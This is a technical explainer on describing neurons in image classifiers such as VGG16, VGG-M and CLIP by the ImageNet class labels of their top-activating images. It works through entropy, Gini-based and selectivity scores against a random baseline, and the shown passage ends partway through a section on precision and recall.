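# Describing neurons in vision networks by the image classes that excite them, and comparing neurons within and across layers

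## Neurons, image classes and how a response is recorded

An image-recognition network takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "ladybird" or "airliner". It computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the whole network until the final scores are mostly right, without anyone assigning tasks to individual neurons. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often begin with a crude method. They run a fixed collection of photographs, the probe set, through the network, pick out the hundred that excite the neuron most, and count the class labels. The hundred might consist of 60 ladybirds, 25 strawberries and 15 photographs of other things. These counts form a vector with one entry per class. Every neuron in every layer gets a vector of the same length, so researchers can score how specialised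 each neuron is and compare any two. The results depend heavily on choices made before the counting, starting with which number to record as the neuron's response.

### From a photograph to one number

The basic part of a convolutional network is the filter, a small block of weights. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a 5 × 5 × 3 filter applied to an image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Starting in one corner, the network multiplies each of the filter's 75 weights by the value underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, which gives a 28 × 28 grid of numbers called the activation map. A layer has many filters, each with its own map, and a filter and its map together make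 up a channel. Six filters produce a stack of six maps, and the next layer's filters slide over that stack as the first layer's filters slid over the colour values.

Each number then passes through a function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through three units in *Neuron Interpretation*. Two have weighted sums of 0.67 and 1.57, which pass through unchanged. The third has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

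A ReLU outputs zero both for a photograph that narrowly fails to excite a neuron and for one that comes nowhere near, so only positive activations carry detail. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the main reason researchers concentrate on the highest activations, since a positive value usually means that some pattern is present in the input. But looking only at the highest activations can miss weaker responses. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, and a list of its top images would contain only snow. More is missed in the visual cortex of monkeys, where many cells fire at a steady baseline rate and certain features push them below it. According to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), the most exciting images therefore cover only half of what such a cell encodes. A neuron's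 output after a ReLU cannot fall below zero, although the sum that enters the ReLU can.

Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Feucht and Bau note that some reserve it for a single position in the map. In this literature, it is more common to count the whole channel as one neuron, since the same weights produce every position. In a fully connected layer, where each unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, a neuron is one unit. Each hidden unit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks of a transformer network also counts as a neuron.

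*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains that each neuron, or channel, in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, produces hundreds of values for a single image. These values form a map, with one value for each position in the image. To rank photographs, one has to reduce each map to a single value, usually its maximum, its mean or the value at its centre. This choice can change the ranking. Suppose a map has nine positions. A small ladybird in the corner of one photograph produces a 9 there and zeros elsewhere, while a photograph of gravel produces a 2 everywhere. The maximum ranks the ladybird first (9 to 2), but the mean (2 to 1) and the centre value (2 to 0) rank the gravel first.

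*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) treats the mean as a measure of how much of a feature the image contains, and the maximum as a measure of the feature's strongest single location. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) concludes that the mean suits low-level features, which spread over the whole map, and the maximum suits objects, which usually appear in one place. This complicates comparisons between early and late layers, because a single rule puts one of them at a disadvantage, and changing the rule between layers makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the layer or the rule. As a compromise, *Concept Whitening* suggests taking the maximum within small regions and then averaging these maxima. The averaging dominates in early layers, where the maps are large, and the maximum dominates in late layers.

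The centre value takes little space to store. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) record it for each channel of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) objects that the centre value favours features typical of the middle of a photograph, and draws a random position instead. Recent methods, such as the one Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) propose in *LINE*, pool over the entire map. Bykov and colleagues rightly remark that the choice depends on the purpose and leaves the network itself unchanged, but it can change which hundred photographs end up on the list.

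### What a class label covers

The photographs and labels nearly always come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the standard version, which has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. It contains about 1.28 million training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation photographs, with exactly 50 per class. The choice of set affects class counts, because with the validation photographs as the probe set, even a perfect ladybird neuron can have at most 50 ladybirds among its top 100 images.

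Each ImageNet photograph has one label, which applies to the whole image. The ImageNet team found photographs by typing class names into search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each photograph showed the named object. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers saw no alternative labels. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. "Car wheel" and "sports car" are also separate classes, even though sports cars have wheels.

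Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the validation photographs and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. Objects from several classes appeared in 33.3% of the images, and 3.8% contained none. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five errors in 1,500 test images. Part of the difference probably comes from how strictly class names are interpreted. The "tiger cat" class, for example, contains domestic cats, South American wild cats and many tigers. Photographs that show several classes are likely to distort class counts more than wrong labels do. A neuron that responds only to keyboards will respond to images labelled "computer mouse", "desktop computer" and "space bar", so it will look less specialised than it is. Near-duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" have the same effect because they split the count.

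A concept is any visual property that a person can name, such as fur, red or a snout, whether or not ImageNet has a class for it. Feucht and Bau describe Network Dissection, a method that compares the regions where a neuron is active with the regions that show a given concept. It found neurons that respond consistently to planes, to heads and to fur. ImageNet has a class or two for planes but none for fur, so a fur neuron's top images will scatter over dog breeds, cats and bears. Very few ImageNet classes are about people, although a great many of the photographs contain them. *Activation Atlases* reports that the activity people evoke in InceptionV1 adds to the scores for "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". A list of classes for a neuron that responds to people could therefore easily look like a list of tools and clothing.

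Even an output neuron, which is trained to respond to one class, can respond most strongly to an image from another. Bykov and colleagues found that the validation image that most excited the "Siberian husky" output neuron of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, came from the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs.

### How much of the photograph reaches a neuron

The label covers the whole photograph, but a neuron in an early layer receives only a small patch of it at each position. This patch is the receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a network without branches:

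$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Each layer widens the patch by an amount that is multiplied by the strides of the layers before it. VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, starts with filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2. A pooling step of width 3 and stride 2 follows, and then the second layer's filters of width 5. The patch for a second-layer neuron is therefore 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels wide. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, give the patch sizes for all five layers. The last column compares them with VGG-M's input size of 224 × 224 pixels.

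| Layer of VGG-M | Patch in pixels | Share of the input image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 7 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27 × 27 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 75 × 75 | 11% |
| 4 | 107 × 107 | 23% |
| 5 | 139 × 139 | 39% |

Russakovsky and colleagues report that the object fills 35.8% of the photograph in an average ImageNet class, so a neuron's patch is about as large as a typical object only in the fifth layer. These patch sizes are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that the pixels with a real influence on a neuron occupy only a fraction of the theoretical patch.

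Suppose a first-layer neuron responds to smooth pale blue, and its best patch in a photograph of an aeroplane is 49 pixels of sky. The count for "airliner" goes up by one, although no part of the aeroplane was in the patch. If many airliners are counted this way, the count reflects how much sky there is in photographs of airliners, which is a fact about ImageNet more than about the neuron. The method in *Activation Atlases* has the same difficulty, although it works differently. It estimates how much a pattern of activity adds to each class score, and in early layers the top classes are fairly arbitrary because a texture without context gives little information about the class.

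A neuron that responds to small patches can still have a meaningful label. Rafegas and colleagues found a neuron in the second layer of VGG-M that is highly selective for "digital clock". A patch of 27 pixels is presumably large enough to contain a few glowing strokes, which few other classes contain.

### A class-count vector from ten images

Suppose a probe set has three classes, and one keeps only the ten top images of each neuron. Three neurons might give these class-count vectors:

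| Neuron | Ladybird | Strawberry | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 7 |

A layer's class-count matrix has the vectors of all its neurons as rows. Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such matrices for the VGG16 network and applied versions of entropy and Pearson correlation to them.

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's top images spread over the classes. Divide each count by the total to get the share $p_c$ of class $c$, and then compute

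$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where an empty class adds nothing. Ten ladybirds out of ten give an entropy of 0. Neuron A has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.30 bits; neuron C, the most specialised of the three, has 1.16. The largest possible value with three classes is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be 9.97, but a hundred images cannot fall into more than a hundred classes, so a top-100 list never gets beyond 6.64.

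Pearson correlation compares two neurons. It asks whether their counts rise above their own averages in the same classes:

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (a_c - \bar a)(b_c - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_c (a_c - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_c (b_c - \bar b)^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. It is 0.92 for neurons A and B, and −0.89 for A and C.

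Strongly negative values like that last one occur because the example is so small. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that has only ladybirds and a neuron that has only strawberries correlate at −0.001, because both have zeros in the other 998 classes. Correlations between unlike neurons are therefore close to zero. A single large count can also make the correlation high, which is an example of the sensitivity to outliers that Bykov and colleagues mention. Two neurons that share 60 ladybirds correlate at 0.99 even if their other 40 images all come from different classes. Both formulas also treat every pair of classes as equally unrelated, so a whippet neuron is as far from an Italian greyhound neuron as from an airliner neuron.

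Longon and colleagues apply the same correlation to the responses themselves, summing over images instead of classes. This comparison is stricter because two neurons can have identical class counts without sharing any top images.

### One cell or many

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether one cell stands for one object. In the local view, each object is represented by one cell or a handful, such as a "grandmother cell" that fires only for one's grandmother. In the distributed view, many cells respond to any object, each to some feature that other objects share, and only the pattern across all of them identifies the object. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in the human hippocampus that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other actors. Feucht and Bau write that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of that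 study, has since come to doubt this line of work. Cao et al. (2025) report cells that fit neither extreme because each responds to a group of faces with similar features, whoever the faces belong to.

Rafegas and colleagues extend the argument to networks, speculating that a neuron with few classes among its top images belongs to a local code and a neuron with many classes to a distributed one. A mixed vector might also come from a neuron that takes part in several unrelated features at once, which researchers call superposition. Whether single neurons are the right units to study is a separate question. A pure vector does not establish a local code, because fifty neurons could each have only ladybirds among their top images, and the network's response to ladybirds would still be spread over all fifty.

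## Counting the classes among a neuron's top 100 images in VGG16 and VGG-M

Two projects at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona applied class counts to every convolutional layer of a trained network. Sadeghi worked on VGG16, which has 13 such layers, and Rafegas and colleagues worked on VGG-M, which has five. They turned the counts into different scores, but both concluded that neurons become more specialised from the early layers to the late ones. Neither paper gives the score that a random list of photographs would get. Knowing that baseline changes how one should interpret the reported scores, especially for VGG16.

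### The multi-faceted degree

VGG16 has 4,224 neurons in its convolutional layers, which are grouped into five blocks. The first two layers have 64 neurons each, and the last six have 512 each. Sadeghi built a class-count matrix for each layer from the top 100 ImageNet images of each neuron. The first layer's matrix has 64 rows, one per neuron, and 1,000 columns, one per class. Each row adds up to 100, so at least 900 of its 1,000 entries are zero.

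Sadeghi calls a neuron single-faceted if it responds strongly to one particular class, and multi-faceted if images from a range of classes activate it. To put a number on this, Sadeghi's method combines two measures of each row. One is the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequally people share wealth. Here the classes take the place of the people and the images take the place of the money. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula:

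$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

The counts $c_{(1)}, \dots, c_{(N)}$ run from smallest to largest, and $N$ is the number of classes. In the earlier example with three classes, neuron A's ten top images were six ladybirds, three strawberries and one airliner, so its shares in ascending order are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying them by 5/6, 3/6 and 1/6 and adding the products gives 1/3. The index is 1 minus twice this sum, or 0.33. Neuron C, with seven airliners, has an index of 0.40.

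Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index met all of them. One requirement is that adding people with no money must increase the inequality, which makes sense for wealth but is awkward for class counts. If the probe set had 1,000 classes instead of three and neuron A still had the same ten top images, its index would rise from 0.33 to 0.998. With 100 images and 1,000 classes, the index must lie between 0.90, when every image comes from a different class, and 0.999, when all come from one. Sadeghi chose the Gini index partly for being independent of the vector's length, which holds if every entry is duplicated but not if empty classes are added.

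The other measure is flatness, which comes from audio processing. Engineers traditionally calculate the flatness of a sound by dividing the geometric mean of its spectrum by the arithmetic mean. Hiss has a flat spectrum and a whistle has a peaked one. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so this version would give every row of a class-count matrix a flatness of zero. Madhu (2009), in *Note on measures for spectral flatness*, proposed a more robust version based on entropy, and Sadeghi adopted it:

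$$\log_2(F+1) = \frac{H}{\log_2 N}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the row. The flatness $F$ is 0 if all images come from one class and 1 if they spread evenly over all $N$ classes. The multi-faceted degree is $F/G$. For neuron A it is 0.76/0.33, or 2.29, and for the more specialised neuron C it is 0.66/0.40, or 1.65.

With real ImageNet counts the degree never gets that high, because the Gini index $G$ is always at least 0.90, and dividing by it raises the flatness by at most 11%. The multi-faceted degree is therefore little more than the entropy on a different scale.

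### Early and late layers of VGG16

Sadeghi found higher degrees in the shallow layers than in the deep ones. To identify single-faceted and multi-faceted neurons, Sadeghi calculated a p-value for each neuron from the degrees of the others in its layer, with a cut-off of 0.05. The labels therefore depend on the layer, and a neuron with 50 classes among its top images might be single-faceted in an early layer but ordinary in a late one. The share of single-faceted neurons grew with depth, and the share of multi-faceted neurons shrank. The degrees of the single-faceted neurons also fell with depth, while those of the multi-faceted neurons stayed about the same.

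As a visual check, Sadeghi took the top 100 patches of a neuron and extracted eight basic images from them with independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. Neurons with high degrees tended to give eight blurred images that looked unlike each other, and neurons with low degrees gave clearer shapes. This supports the score only weakly, because there are only a handful of examples and Sadeghi picked some of them by eye. The degree describes each neuron alone, but Sadeghi also used the class-count matrix to correlate neurons with each other.

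An earlier paper, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), uses "multi-faceted" differently, for neurons that respond to several kinds of image, even within a single class. Its example is the output neuron for "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. If all the neuron's top images had the label "grocery store", its multi-faceted degree would be zero.

The highest degree Sadeghi reports for any neuron is 0.63, and the mean is 0.53. Sadeghi remarks that many neurons have high degrees, although the values are not very high. It is hard to say what counts as high without knowing the range.

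### The score of a random list

The following calculation is not in Sadeghi's paper. Suppose a neuron's top 100 images were a random draw from 1,000 equally common classes. The probability that a given class is missing from the list is $0.999^{100}$, or 0.905, so about 95 classes appear. Around 90 appear once and four or five appear twice. Such a list has an entropy of 6.55 bits, a flatness of 0.58 and a Gini index of 0.91, which gives a degree of 0.634. If the 95 classes were equally frequent, the degree would be 0.64. The maximum degree, reached when all 100 images come from different classes, is 0.653.

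The highest value in VGG16 is thus about what chance would give, and the top images of the network's most "multi-faceted" neuron have no visible relation to the class labels. That neuron could respond to several kinds of object, as the term suggests, but a neuron that responds to a diagonal edge anywhere in the picture would get the same score.

This baseline assumes that $N$ is the number of classes, but in Sadeghi's printed formula it is the number of neurons in the layer. If that were correct, random lists would score 1.24 in layers of 64 neurons, 1.00 in layers of 128, 0.84 in layers of 256 and 0.72 in layers of 512. The degree would then fall from the early blocks to the late ones even if no neuron preferred any class. The printed symbol is most likely a slip, because Sadeghi states that the flatness lies between 0 and 1, which would not hold in a layer of 64 neurons, and the reported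 maximum is under the ceiling of 0.653. Still, the trend across layers is the paper's main result, and a reader who wanted to rely on it would have to recompute it.

The mean of 0.53 is clearly below chance. It corresponds to a list spread evenly over about 60 classes, so the labels carry some information about a typical neuron. The mean also limits how specialised the late layers can be, because the last two blocks contain 3,072 of the 4,224 neurons. Even if every earlier neuron had the maximum degree of 0.63, the neurons in these two blocks would have to average at least 0.49, the degree of a list spread evenly over about 47 classes, to produce an overall mean of 0.53. At most a third of them could have a degree below 0.2. Sadeghi's claim that most neurons in higher layers are single-faceted can therefore be true only in the loose sense that they respond to fewer classes than the early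 neurons do.

### Counting distinct classes in VGG-M

Rafegas and colleagues started from the same kind of list, with up to 100 image patches per neuron, but gave more weight to patches that excite the neuron more. The weight $w_j$ of patch $j$ is its activation divided by the neuron's highest activation for any image. The activation-weighted frequency of class $c$ is the sum of the weights of its patches, divided by the sum of all weights:

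$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches, usually 100. Next, they took the smallest number of classes whose frequencies add up to a chosen threshold, and called this number $M$. The label-based selectivity index is

$$\gamma = \frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

It is 1 if a single class is enough and 0 if the neuron needs as many classes as there are patches.

With a threshold below 1, the index could leave out classes that contribute very little. Rafegas and colleagues set the threshold to 1 in their experiments, so every class on the list counts, however small its weight, and $M$ is the number of distinct classes. For the neuron with 60 ladybirds, 25 strawberries and 15 photographs of other things, $M$ is 17 and the index is 0.84 if the last 15 all come from different classes. With a threshold of 0.85 and equal weights, ladybirds and strawberries would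 be enough, so $M$ would be 2 and the index would be 0.99.

The table gives both scores for some idealised lists. The multi-faceted degree again assumes 1,000 classes.

| The 100 top images | Distinct classes (M) | Label-based index | Multi-faceted degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ladybirds | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 ladybirds, 25 strawberries, 15 single images | 17 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Five images from each of 20 classes | 20 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
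| Two or three images from each of 40 classes | 40 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| A random draw from all of ImageNet | 95 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| One image from each of 100 classes | 100 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

Rafegas and colleagues found no class-selective neurons in the shallow layers of VGG-M. They first appear in noticeable numbers in the third layer, where about 5% of neurons are quite selective and a few have an index close to 1. The share then rises steadily. In the fifth layer, more than half of the 512 neurons have an index above 0.6, so their top images come from about 40 classes or fewer, and 20% of the 512 have top images from fewer than 20 classes. Two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S, gave similar results.

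A random list of 100 images has about 95 classes, so 40 is far from chance. These results are better evidence of specialisation in late layers than the degrees for VGG16. They do not show that each neuron has its own class, because a neuron whose top 100 images come from 40 classes has an average of only 2.5 images from each.

The claim about shallow layers also has an exception. The introduction to the same paper mentions a "digital clock" neuron in the second layer. That layer has 256 neurons, so a single neuron is only 0.4% of the layer and would hardly be visible in a bar chart. The introduction also names a neuron for "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, in the third layer and one for "ladybug" in the fifth.

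With the threshold at 1, the index depends only on how many classes appear, not on how many images each class has. A neuron with 84 ladybird images and 16 images from 16 other classes gets 0.84. A neuron with five or six images from each of 17 classes gets the same score, although no class dominates. The multi-faceted degree separates the two, at 0.09 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

Neither score records which classes are involved, so a neuron whose top 100 images are all ladybirds gets the same scores as one whose top 100 are all airliners. Both scores also ignore every image below the top 100. The mean-based selectivity index includes those images, because it compares a neuron's average response to the class that excites it most with its average response to all the other classes.

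### Colour runs the other way

Rafegas and colleagues showed, by measuring colour as well as class, that neurons in early layers can have specialities even when their class scores are low. They averaged each neuron's top patches, weighted by activation, into a single picture called the neuron feature. This picture shows a recognisable shape if the patches are alike and is blurred if they differ.

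They then looked at the colours of the pixels in this picture, giving more weight to pixels that vary little from patch to patch. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the main direction in which these colours vary, and $\mathbf{b}$ the axis along which only brightness changes. The colour selectivity index is the angle between them in degrees, divided by 90:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90}\arccos\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

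A picture in shades of grey gets 0, and one in which only the hue changes gets 1. About 40% of neurons are colour-selective in the first layer, 30% in the second, and around 20% in the deeper layers. Some of the deeper neurons respond to a colour and an object together, such as one in the fourth layer that responds to red mushrooms.

So colour selectivity falls with depth while class selectivity rises. A first-layer neuron that responds only to one shade of blue is highly specialised, yet its class counts may look almost random. It is fair to conclude that class names describe neurons better in higher layers, but not that neurons become more specialised in general.

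The colour index gives a low score both to neurons that ignore colour and to neurons that respond to any vivid colour, because patches in many different strong colours average out to grey.

Rafegas and colleagues also tested whether colour matters to the network as a whole. VGG-M's top answer was wrong for 27.5% of colour photographs and 51.1% of grey versions of the same photographs. The right class was missing from its top five answers for 10.1% of the colour photographs and 26.4% of the grey ones. Some of the increase in errors is probably because grey pictures are unfamiliar to a network trained on colour ones, so the test gives an upper limit on how much the network needs colour.

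### Dog breeds and red objects

Class counts are most misleading for neurons that respond to something broader than a class. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs equally and to nothing else. A hundred random dog photographs cover about 68 of ImageNet's 120 breeds, so the neuron gets a label-based index of 0.32 and a multi-faceted degree of 0.54. That degree is slightly above the mean for VGG16, so by Sadeghi's measure a perfect dog detector is slightly more multi-faceted than the average neuron.

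The result depends on how finely the dataset divides dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers of the ImageNet challenge replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. This implies that there were roughly 30 breeds the year before, which would have given the same neuron an index of 0.72. With the labels of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark that has a single class for dogs, the index would have been 1.00. Rafegas and colleagues were aware of the problem. Next to some neurons they show a cloud of broader terms from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree and supplies ImageNet's classes. These terms help a person spot a dog neuron but are not used to calculate the index.

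Other neurons respond to a property shared by classes in different parts of the tree. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) presents a tool that shows each neuron's average response to each class, and applies it to GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In an intermediate layer, the four neurons most relevant to the class "strawberry" respond to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and natural objects with a triangular outline. Unripe strawberries and grey pictures of strawberries do not activate the "red" neuron, and the network often misclassifies them. This neuron is clearly important for recognising strawberries, and a single word describes it, but its top images could come from any class of red things. The imaginary neuron with 60 ladybirds and 25 strawberries may be similar, since both are red with small spots.

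The same work also shows that neurons selective for groups of classes emerge with depth. To find neurons for a group such as wheeled vehicles, the tool divides the lower quartile of a neuron's responses to vehicles by the upper quartile of its responses to everything else. The ratio is high only if most vehicles excite the neuron more than most other images do. No neuron in an early layer of GoogLeNet responded selectively to wheeled vehicles, but some neurons in a later layer did. Other neurons responded to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because the two groups appear in similar poses.

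Researchers have tried several ways of telling a dog neuron from a neuron with no pattern. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) calculate the entropy of the same activation-weighted class frequencies that Rafegas and colleagues used, but for the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active units. They found that some units with high entropy were impossible to interpret, while others responded to a visual style their images shared.

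To separate such cases, Lim and colleagues add the standard deviation of the labels, reasoning that ImageNet's labels follow the WordNet hierarchy. A unit for dogs would have high entropy but a low standard deviation, because the breeds are close together in the list. A unit for the colour blue would have high values of both. The standard deviation takes little computation, but it depends on how the classes are numbered, and it still doesn't distinguish a unit for blue from a unit with no pattern.

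Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the tree itself. For the set of classes $C$ that activate a unit, they find the smallest WordNet category $h$ that contains them all. The coverage of the unit is the share of the ImageNet classes in that category that activate it:

$$\text{Coverage}(C) = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of ImageNet classes under $h$. A second number, the average distance in the tree from the classes up to $h$, measures how general the category is.

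The dog neuron with 68 breeds would have a coverage of 0.57. If a single strawberry were added to its list, the smallest common category would include almost everything in ImageNet, and the coverage would fall below 0.1. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that one odd class can lower a coherent unit's coverage too much. They also point out that a unit with one class always has a coverage of 1, so coverage means little without the distance.

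They applied this measure to DINOv2, a 40-layer vision transformer that learned from images without labels, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer. In layer 24, most units responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responded to seven species of bird, with a coverage of 0.119. In layer 36, 90 units responded to several classes that together made up a complete category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The two scores from Barcelona would have been lower for all of these units because each responded to more than one class. These results are for autoencoder units, so they do not show that single neurons in VGG16 or VGG-M correspond to categories in the same way.

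*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that does not need class labels. It uses a separate, pretrained image encoder to measure how similar the images that activate a neuron are to each other. The score covers a large set of images and weights each by its activation, because a fixed number of top images suits some neurons better than others. A dog neuron should score high, since photographs of dogs resemble each other whatever the breed. The score of a neuron for red things depends on how much weight the encoder gives to colour, so the measure relies on an arbitrary choice of encoder instead of an arbitrary list of classes.

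### Ranking neurons by entropy in CLIP

Researchers still study newer networks by taking a neuron's top images, counting their labels and calculating a score. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) applies this method to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP often fails to match properties to the right objects. For example, when asked for "a green square" in a picture with a red square and a green circle, it highlights both. The researchers suspected that single neurons in CLIP's vision encoder, the part that processes images, mix several properties.

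ImageNet classes would have been little use for testing this, so they drew 500 simple pictures. Each picture contains one to five objects, and each object has one of five shapes, six colours and five positions, giving 16 possible features. They recorded 24,576 neurons, 1,024 from the MLP output in each of the 24 transformer blocks. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures with the highest activation, counted how often each feature occurred and converted the counts into shares. They then examined the neurons whose shares had the lowest entropy.

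The top pictures for each of these neurons mostly showed a single object and shared clear features, usually more than one. Neuron 563 in block 16 responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink, and neuron 447 in block 22 to circles, pentagons and the middle of the picture. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues interpret this as superposition. Neurons with high entropy showed no consistent pattern. The researchers sensibly think these neurons are more likely to respond to features that are rare or absent in the drawings than to be meaningless. The same caution applies to the early layers of VGG16 and VGG-M, because the labels leave out edges, colours and textures, even though the probe set is rich.

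The ranking itself accounts for some of the mixing. Every object has exactly one shape, one colour and one position, so each of these three groups receives a third of the counts. For top pictures with a single object, this gives the following entropies for idealised neurons:

| What the neuron responds to | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| No preference | 3.99 |
| Circles and squares of any colour, anywhere | 3.55 |
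| Anything red, anywhere | 3.13 |
| Pink circles and pink squares, anywhere | 2.69 |
| Red circles in the centre | 1.58 |

A neuron that responds only to red has an entropy of at least 3.13 bits, and it ranks behind a neuron that needs a particular colour and one of two shapes. Researchers who examine only the lowest entropies will therefore find many neurons that combine a colour with a shape or a position. However, responding to two shapes instead of one does not improve a neuron's rank, so the combination of circles and squares in neuron 563 is better evidence of mixing than its preference for pink. The activation maps also suggest mixing, since the neuron was strongly active for pictures with its preferred features and only weakly active for a picture with just a triangle.

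The size of the probe set is another limit. If the number of objects per picture is evenly distributed, about 100 of the 500 pictures contain a single object, and only about 17 of those are red. The rest of a perfect "red" neuron's top 30 would have to be pictures that also contain other colours.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), members of the Barcelona group, adapted the group's index in *Color in Visual-Language Models* to study a version of CLIP with a convolutional vision encoder. They kept the activation-weighted frequencies but replaced the ImageNet classes with colour labels. They tested the model on 495,000 pictures of colour words, each written in a different colour from the one it names, on a background of a third colour. In the lower layers they found many neurons for black, white and grey, and many for particular colours. Neurons for a particular written colour word became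 more common with depth. A few neurons responded to the same colour as a word, as the colour of the letters and as a background, some of them in surprisingly shallow layers.

With ImageNet classes as labels, almost the same formula had yielded practically no specialised neurons in the shallow layers of VGG-M. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ, but it suggests that a trend across layers depends as much on the labels as on the neurons.

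Arias and colleagues measured general colour selectivity differently from the earlier paper, by comparing a neuron's activation for its top 100 patches with its activation for grey versions of them. They found slightly less colour selectivity in CLIP than in networks trained to recognise objects. They suggest that CLIP's training on captioned images may have turned some colour neurons into pattern neurons, which the network needs for reading text.

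*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether pruning, the removal of most of a model's weights, makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. For each class, Zhang selects the 50 MLP units in the last block with the largest estimated effect on that class's score, then calculates the share of each unit's activation that comes from each class. These shares cover all the images instead of the top 100, so their entropy is not capped by the length of the list. Because a unit can have low entropy but respond mainly to the wrong class, Zhang also measures how well its activation separates images of the class it was selected for from all other images.

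Pruned networks usually need further training to regain their accuracy, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy of the network the same extra training. The extra training alone changed the units' scores about as much as pruning did. Without the unpruned copy, Zhang could easily have attributed the effects of the extra training to pruning.

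## Testing whether a neuron's top class makes it a detector of that class

A neuron whose top 100 images are all ladybirds has a perfect label-based selectivity index, but it may not be a ladybird detector. The largest ImageNet classes have 1,300 training photographs, so if the ladybird class is one of them, the top 100 images include only 7.7% of it. The other 1,200 ladybirds might fill the next 1,200 places in the ranking, or they might be scattered among a million photographs of other things. The top 100 also don't show how often other classes excite the neuron a little less strongly.

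### Hits, misses and false alarms

To find out, one can choose a threshold, treat the neuron as a yes-or-no test for ladybirds, and count its errors over the whole probe set. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that are ladybirds. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of all ladybirds that are above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that are above it. On ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, an imaginary neuron might give these results:

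| Threshold | Ladybirds above it | Other images above it | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0 | 100% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Medium | 650 | 1,280 | 34% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Low | 1,170 | 64,000 | 1.8% | 90% | 5% |

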